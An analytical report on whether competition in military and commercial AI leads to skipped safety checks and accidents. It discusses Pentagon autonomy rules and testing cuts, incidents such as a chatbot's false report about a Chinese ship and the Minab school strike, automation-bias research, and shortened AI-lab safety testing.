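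Supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. In 2023 the department extended this exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so Blue's boats in the strait could qualify if an operator were watching them. The exemption makes sense for defences that have only seconds to act, but the flash-war argument is also strongest for close-range defence. Exempt weapons must still meet ordinary testing requirements.

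It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. Either way, the best-known American check on autonomous weapons had blocked no weapons in its first seven years, though it may have discouraged some proposals.

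Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive, and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued in July for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials who dislike a restriction a regular chance to remove it. Congress may limit their freedom to do so, since a Senate panel has approved rules of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

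### Too few people to check

Rules on testing have little effect without people to apply them. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46. This office oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected the cut to save about $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut does not reduce testing by half, but it leaves fewer independent experts to notice when a test is badly designed.

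The best evidence about practice comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme published on October 14, 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Under the programme, teams should verify their systems and monitor them after deployment. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports the review's findings that the division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were incomplete as of April.

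GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Their answers appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026):

- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the requirements for their project did not match the Responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

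Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are. But it shows that a written principle may not reach the people who build a system.

The department's Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before Hegseth signed the January strategy, so the strategy cannot explain all of these problems. The council resumed meeting in August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. They also said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being reorganised. Such neglect can result from haste, if urgent projects take staff away from checking, but it can also happen in any large organisation.

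The Pentagon created the Responsible AI programme partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops would use AI sooner if they trusted it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If he is right, Hegseth's trade-off between speed and safety is partly false, and race models are partly wrong to assume that precautions always slow a competitor down. A military that fields an untested system may lose more time later, when the system fails or crews refuse to use it. But that delay would come after the monthly report on deployment speed, and a different official may have to deal with it.

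### What China, Ukraine and Russia say

Chinese official texts also combine ambition with calls for restraint. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent" warfare was approaching, that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and that the technological gap might grow. Hegseth used an American lead as a reason to hurry, while the Chinese government used its own lag. If a lead and a lag can both justify speed, better information about who is ahead might not slow either side.

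In a December 2021 position paper on military AI for the United Nations, China's diplomats urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. Diplomats write such papers for foreign readers, but Chinese officers and defence researchers also write about military AI for each other. Sam Bresnick studied their Chinese-language journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers worried that their forces lacked good data and reliable systems, and some feared that AI would cause unintended escalation. Chinese concern about accidents is therefore not limited to statements for foreign readers, though researchers' articles do not bind commanders.

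No public Chinese audit resembles GAO's. Chinese texts can show that rivalry is one motive for investing in AI, but outsiders cannot learn from them whether Chinese testers have lost staff or whether commanders have waived a review. This imbalance may make the United States look more careless than China because it publishes more. It also lets China learn more about American intentions than the United States can learn about China's. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of Trump's June memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), less than three weeks after he signed it.

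Combat is pushing Ukraine toward autonomous drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Much of the interest comes from radio jamming, which makes a remotely piloted drone useless but may not stop one that can follow a target by itself. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to estimates in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so making them more reliable has an immediate effect on the fighting.

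Russian officials have argued at the United Nations that existing international law already covers autonomous weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

The war in Ukraine is good evidence that an enemy's countermeasures can push armies towards autonomy, but poor evidence about whether an unsafe system could start a war, because the two countries are already fighting. The concern is that other armies will copy the systems that work there and station them along borders still at peace, where an error could set off a flash war. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a Pentagon Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems to all the services. By early December, its organisers had issued a memo with near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo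 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He cited an estimate of about $5 billion for AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total. He thought a security dilemma described the situation better, and its main danger was a rush to deploy unsafe systems.

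For the 2026 budget year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, only about 1.3% of a total request of roughly $1.01 trillion. This implies growth of about 18% a year from Scharre's figure, although the newer figure includes whole drones and boats while Scharre's covers only research.

The total American defence budget request for 2026 was 13% higher than the year before. That might count as abnormally fast growth under Wallace's definition, although AI accounts for little of it. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of the three years to 2025, which is fast, but so steady that it is hard to call it a reaction to American AI. China does not publish a figure for military AI spending. The available figures still support Scharre's conclusion about the term "arms race", though less strongly than in 2021.

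Budgets may be the wrong measure, however. Hegseth's strategy relies on what he calls "hundreds of billions" of dollars in private investment, none of which appears in the defence budget. A military can also speed up at almost no cost by shortening a test or signing a waiver. The argument about accidents depends less on whether governments are spending abnormally than on whether they are changing their checks in response to each other.

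Rivals may have different goals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the United States, by contrast, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). China could compete hard in drones and targeting software without joining a race to superintelligence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise contrasts American acceleration with a Chinese model of spreading AI widely.

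If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States could create the competitor it is rushing to beat. They recommend that it improve safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. A supporter of the January strategy could answer that China's intentions may change quickly and secretly, so a country that waits for proof may wait too long. That argument is weaker for a country that leads in AI and has nuclear forces that can survive an attack.

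Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and bring about a real race. Hegseth's memo fits this warning closely, since he referred to the race and then listed testing among the things to speed up.

But that does not show he would have kept the old rules without a rival. In the same memo, he attacks bureaucracy and "social ideology", and he defended the cuts to the testing office partly as saving money. An administration that dislikes regulation might have loosened the checks anyway and used China as a convenient argument. Separating the two motives would require comparing the Pentagon's rules for AI with its rules for equipment in which no rival is close. If officials loosened both equally, rivalry would explain little of the change.

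### The United States and China on paper

Rivals sometimes agree to limits. In November 2024, during a period of poor relations, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that both governments saw a danger in automating that decision. The statement includes no means of verification and does not cover AI that detects attacks or advises leaders. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and suggest that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to do the same.

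American rules have changed since the statement. Guidance that accompanied Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". Congress had put a similar principle of human control into a defence law in December 2024, which a president cannot repeal by memorandum, and the rescission does not mean that Trump plans to automate a launch. But it does show how easily a new government can withdraw a written commitment, even without objecting to its content.

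After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Like the Cold War hotline, the channel could help leaders keep an incident from escalating if they had time to use it. It would not slow development or reinstate a safety test that had been dropped. Within a week of the announcement, Hegseth had signed the counter-drone memo and announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

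Experts outside government have done some of the preparatory work. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a shared glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions matter because an incident channel would be of little use if the two sides meant different things by "autonomous". Because the participants do not speak for their governments, they can discuss limits that officials are not ready to propose, but what they agree on does not commit either government.

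### Wider agreements and the UN talks

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise to test systems throughout their use, to have senior officials review the most consequential ones, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments address the second and third steps of the argument. The promises are not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

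A later joint declaration drew less support. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. His remark is useful evidence for the first step because he was arguing for limits and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure against them.

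The United Nations discusses autonomous weapons in a group of government experts in Geneva, which had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of a possible international instrument. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, told the group that they supported "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Cove compares this phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The wording matters because a battery that fires by itself while an operator watches a screen might meet a requirement for appropriate judgement but not one for meaningful control.

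The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a result that nearly all the others want. In December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. A year later the United States, which had voted in favour, also opposed a resolution on the subject. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the group, as other governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty without those three countries might discourage exports of autonomous weapons and make them less respectable, but it would not bind the militaries whose machines are most likely to encounter each other in a crisis.

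## Reported accidents and near misses with military AI

Since 2024, journalists have reported several cases in which AI systems used by armed forces produced wrong output. A rule that a person must check the output matters only in such cases. For each one, we need to know what failed, what part AI played, who noticed and when, and whether competition contributed.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. They were acting on a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18. Some later accounts wrongly date the event to September.

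The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account in detail:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot this information, a mix of public material and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals). The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
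3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which then circulated through the military.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
5. Just before the operation began, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called the operation off.

The analyst might have caught the chatbot's error by checking the manifest. Once the claim was in a standard report, readers had little reason to suspect it came from a chatbot. They may also have thought that signals intelligence and public sources independently supported it, when a single chatbot had interpreted both. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while most other accounts blame the chatbot. Both views are reasonable,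 since the chatbot made the mistake and the analyst passed it on.

All of this depends on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, and not every detail comes from all four. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* make it possible to separate some of the claims:

| What CNN reported | Unnamed sources for it |
|---|---|
| American forces moved to intercept the ship | Four |
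| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| The report "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |
| Younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny | Several |

The many articles that repeat the story do not independently confirm it, and some change it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes the claim about similar errors to CNN's "sources", in the plural. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes the alleged components as "nuclear arms".

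CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. TechRadar points out that it is also not publicly known what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. The last check may have worked as intended, if officials always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship. But it may be that someone just happened to have doubts that day, in which case the next false report might get through.

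### Would boarding the ship have started a war?

The Argentine article *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, in Perfil, notes that too little information is public to tell whether the operation would have led to a clash. The source who said it "almost started a war" may have known more or been exaggerating.

The United States and China had a similar dispute in 1993 that did not involve AI. American officials claimed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China protested but did not use force. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target, and an American bomber hit it, killing three Chinese journalists. Large protests followed in China, but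 the government again did not respond with force.

These cases suggest that a mistaken boarding would probably have caused a diplomatic crisis rather than a war. But China's armed forces were much weaker in the 1990s, and neither incident involved American troops fighting their way onto a Chinese ship. If the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, people could have died before either government understood what had happened. The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents a week after CNN's article, so they could not have used it in the spring.

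A war that began this way would have been unintended escalation under the fog of war rather than a flash war, because people chose to launch the operation and had time to reconsider.

### Did competition cause the error?

American officials told CNN that they see AI as a way to make battlefield decisions faster and to avoid falling behind China. The January 2026 strategy was meant to spread such tools, and more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months. Some intelligence officials said this rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. According to Outlook India, officials also said there was no single set of standards for verifying the tools' output.

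In Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, says that AI is vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. He expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes how an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds but wait hours or days for others to validate the sources or approve the report. That delay gives an analyst in a hurry a reason to skip validation or approval.

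This is good evidence that competition helped to bring chatbots into analysts' work. But nobody has reported that this analyst skipped a check because of competition with China. The war with Iran was a more immediate reason to hurry, and analysts might use a chatbot because it saves work. To show that rivalry was the reason, an investigator would need to know how much time the analyst had, who set the deadline, and what checks the command required before it introduced the tool.

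No official inquiry into the case is publicly known. The closest thing is a letter to President Trump from two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, described in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They asked for a briefing by November 11, mainly about Trump's own use of chatbots, and mentioned the ship as an example of misuse. They also asked about past incidents in which chatbots had caused concern.

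Feng (2026) covered the story for China's state-run Global Times in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told the newspaper that the advantages of AI bring risks when speed takes precedence over verification. Shen's comment is far milder than an accusation that the United States had planned a provocation would have been, though an expert's comment in state media is not a government statement.

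### Why people accept a machine's mistake

The analyst's behaviour looks like automation bias, or too much trust in a machine. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it against other evidence. Passing on the chatbot's claim about the cargo would be an error of commission.

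Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. The automated system falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Some later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, so people's later explanations of why they believed a machine may be unreliable.

Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, to make them more careful, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. Making a named officer responsible for an AI-assisted report may therefore do little unless the officer has made checking a habit.

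Experiments closer to targeting have mostly used civilians as participants. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked students and online volunteers to decide whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with no experience of AI were slightly wary of it. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This would be a problem for a military that gives millions of staff a new AI tool in a few months, because many of them would soon know a little about AI.

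Chatbots may make the problem worse because they write fluently whether or not they are right. Research at the Wharton business school, reported by Defense One (2026), found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the models' judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

None of these people were intelligence analysts working with classified material, who have more training and more to lose. But the airline pilots were well-trained professionals too, and their training did not protect them. The Patriot crews of 2003 behaved in much the same way in a real war.

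A more accurate tool may not lead to fewer errors if people stop checking it. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of its reports and analysts catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of reports go out with a mistake. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of its reports, but analysts come to trust it and catch only 10% of its errors, 0.9% of reports still go out with a mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American strikes hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Nobody caught the error in time. The United States has not officially disclosed whether AI helped select the school as a target.

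Accounts of the cause have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed humans rather than AI. The same month, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), in Military Times, reported preliminary findings that sources had described to CNN. According to those findings, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

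Bloomberg News later reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. This does not necessarily contradict the accounts from March, since people can be to blame for relying too much on AI, and software can be working normally when someone gives it old data.

The investigators' full report could settle how much AI contributed, but the Pentagon has not released it. The inquiry began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials described the investigation as all but complete for several months, though a Pentagon official said it was continuing. The House and Senate have each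 drafted provisions to force the report's release.

Even if the report confirms Bloomberg's account, it may not show that AI was necessary for the mistake. The CIA misidentified the Belgrade embassy in 1999 without AI, partly because its maps and databases were out of date, and an analyst could have made the same error by hand in Minab. AI may have changed the pace, however. According to *Military Times*, citing *The Washington Post*, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. That averages one target every 86 seconds. But 50 teams sharing the work would each have had about 72 minutes per target, and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war, so the average can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on the school.

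Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had been neglected as a career and had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such posts. His explanation doesn't involve AI or an arms race. If he is right, the checks were already weak before the military began using the software, and the software gave the remaining staff more targets to check.

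The Minab strike was a terrible error that AI may have made more likely, but it is poor evidence that an AI race causes accidents. The pressure for speed came from a plan to overwhelm Iran in the first hours of a war, and Iran was not a serious competitor in AI. The strike also cannot show how an accident leads to war, because the war had already begun.

### A drone boat under tow

The accident that most clearly connects a military AI programme to competition with China was a less deadly one, during a US Navy test off California in 2025. A support boat was towing an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment. DefenseScoop first reported the accident, and Reuters gave more details that August.

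Reuters also described a collision in another test a few weeks later. A drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second one hit its side, flew over the deck and landed in the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

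Rivalry with China explains why the Navy was in a hurry, since large numbers of these boats might help stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It is less clear that the hurry caused the accidents. Tests are meant to find faults, and a navy that took its time would have some accidents in them too. The decision to stop work with a supplier afterwards suggests that at least one check was working. The case would be stronger evidence that rivalry causes accidents if the Navy had skipped an earlier test that would have revealed the fault, or had sent the boats to the Taiwan Strait without fixing it.

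The collision is also a small example of how autonomous boats from different makers can interact badly. If the boats had been armed and belonged to rival navies, each side would have had to decide whether the other had rammed it on purpose.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Most reports of AI errors in combat give no figures. An exception is an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely a person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army still let officers use its lists widely, and one officer said he spent about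 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A human reviewer's 20-second check of the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because most men on the list would pass whether or not they were militants.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. The officers' account is specific and comes from several people, but outsiders cannot inspect the sample, the definition of an error, or the orders analysts received.

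An AI system with a lower error rate can still produce more wrong targets if it generates targets much faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a newer AI-assisted system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. If analysts working by hand had been wrong about 10% of their targets, they would have produced five wrong targets a year. At 100 targets a day, a system that was wrong about only 1% would produce 30 wrong targets in a month.

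Abraham's sources described constant pressure from commanders for more targets after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Hamas had no comparable system for Israel to keep up with, so here too the haste had little to do with an AI race.

In Ukraine, the pressure towards autonomy comes largely from Russian jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But a drone that hits the target its software selected can still kill the wrong people, and neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes how often this happens. Ukrainian drone developers, who know the risks of semi-autonomous targeting well, told Military Times that they immediately recognised the likely cause of the Minab strike, but they had no access to the American investigation.

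### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

These reports show that AI errors can reach military operations and that people sometimes stop them, but not how often either happens. The Pentagon said more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil for tens of millions of prompts, but it has not published a count of serious errors. Suppose that one in 1,000 of 20 million prompts contributed to a report that commanders might act on, and that 1% of those 20,000 reports contained a serious error. Reviewers would miss two of the 200 bad reports if they caught 99% of them, and 20 if they caught 90%. One publicly known near miss is compatible with either figure, because nobody knows how many others remain secret.

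Secrecy affects near misses most. Outsiders can see a destroyed school, but the operation to board the Chinese ship never took place, and the public learned of it only because insiders talked to reporters months later. People who talk to reporters may have their own motives. An officer who wants stricter rules has a reason to blame an error on AI, while a manager responsible for an AI programme has a reason to blame the analyst. Editors also prefer stories about chatbots and nuclear weapons to stories about routine staff errors.

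Intelligence agencies made serious mistakes long before chatbots, as in the *Yinhe* incident and the Belgrade embassy bombing, so even a complete list of AI errors would not show whether AI has made such mistakes more common. To find out, the Pentagon would have to compare similar reports written with and without AI, and count how many were wrong and how many errors reviewers caught. To measure the effect of competition, it would also have to compare urgent projects with slower ones that used similar technology.

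None of the publicly documented cases is a flash war. That is reassuring about the past few years, but armed autonomous systems from hostile states have had few opportunities to trigger one another. As with the false alarms of the Cold War, the record is too short to show that the risk is small.

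## AI companies under competition

Almost none of the reported military accidents show whether a rival's progress led someone to skip a check. Companies and laboratories are easier to study because some keep records of how long their work took and how good it was. Their habits also matter to armed forces because, under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models, a fault that a company misses could reach troops within a month.

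### Racing to publish a protein's structure

The best measurement of how competition affects careful work comes from biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the research.

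Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared. Instead they estimated each protein's potential, using facts that scientists knew before they started (such as the species and the number of earlier papers) to predict how often others would cite the result. They expected teams to crowd into the most promising projects. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th:

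| Outcome | Promising projects compared with unpromising ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race with another team | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from about 1.8 years |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

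The difficulty of promising proteins may explain only a small part of the quality gap, since controlling for their size and complexity reduces it by only about a tenth. As a stronger test, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to fear coming second. The quality of their structures also falls as a protein's potential rises, but less steeply. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between these groups and other teams. By that estimate, competition shortens promising projects by just over four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

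The direct comparison is less convincing. When two teams raced for the same structure, the work took about five months less, but its quality was almost the same as in other projects. Hill and Stein reply that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, often one who never appears. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for an effect on quality comes from indirect measures.

They also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some, at random, that another team was probably working on it. Those scientists said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest. Their score on a list of six quality checks, including repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields gave similar results. Some scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check, so the real drop in quality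 could be larger.

The publicly funded groups took about seven months on average, compared with 20 for the other teams, and their structures were slightly better. They worked on simpler proteins and seldom stopped to write a paper. The harm seems to come from cutting short work that needs time, rather than from speed itself.

A poor protein structure is also much easier to correct than a plane crash. Later teams repeated many of the rushed experiments and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

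### Boeing's race with Airbus

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In its 2020 final report, it put production pressure first among five themes and traced it to competition with Airbus. In 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, had agreed to buy 260 aircraft from the Airbus A320 family. Boeing responded within weeks by deciding to fit new engines to the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.

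The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Telling pilots more might have led regulators to require simulator training, which airlines wanted to avoid. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was required.

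The committee also blamed concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, so haste was one cause among several. But investigators could trace how pressure from a lost order led to a design decision because they had internal documents and sworn testimony, and no inquiry into an AI accident has had comparable access.

Boeing's haste contributed to a crisis in which US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months and the company lost more than $20 billion. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. Competition becomes dangerous when those reasons are weak, for instance because buyers can't judge a product's safety or because the harm falls on other people, both of which are common in AI.

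Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, later applied this reasoning to the race for AGI in his chapter of the RAND collection. If he is right that haste makes companies cut corners, their records should show shorter tests or looser rules when a rival catches up.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI launched the model a day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

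In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine its newest models from months to days. Testers blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could be true, since a program can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automated tests cannot replace an expert who needs weeks to think of a new way for the model to fail.

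In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks. Built In, a technology news site, claims that internal memos show OpenAI rushing out its next model, GPT-5.2, despite known risks. The code red is good evidence that Google's success made OpenAI hurry, but the claim about known risks is less well supported because OpenAI has not published the memos.

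### Promises that depend on rivals

Changes to written safety policies are easier to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

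Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a pause by one developer may not reduce the risk to society, because that risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it loosened its promise before any rival had forced it to.

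The new policy includes commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
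| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

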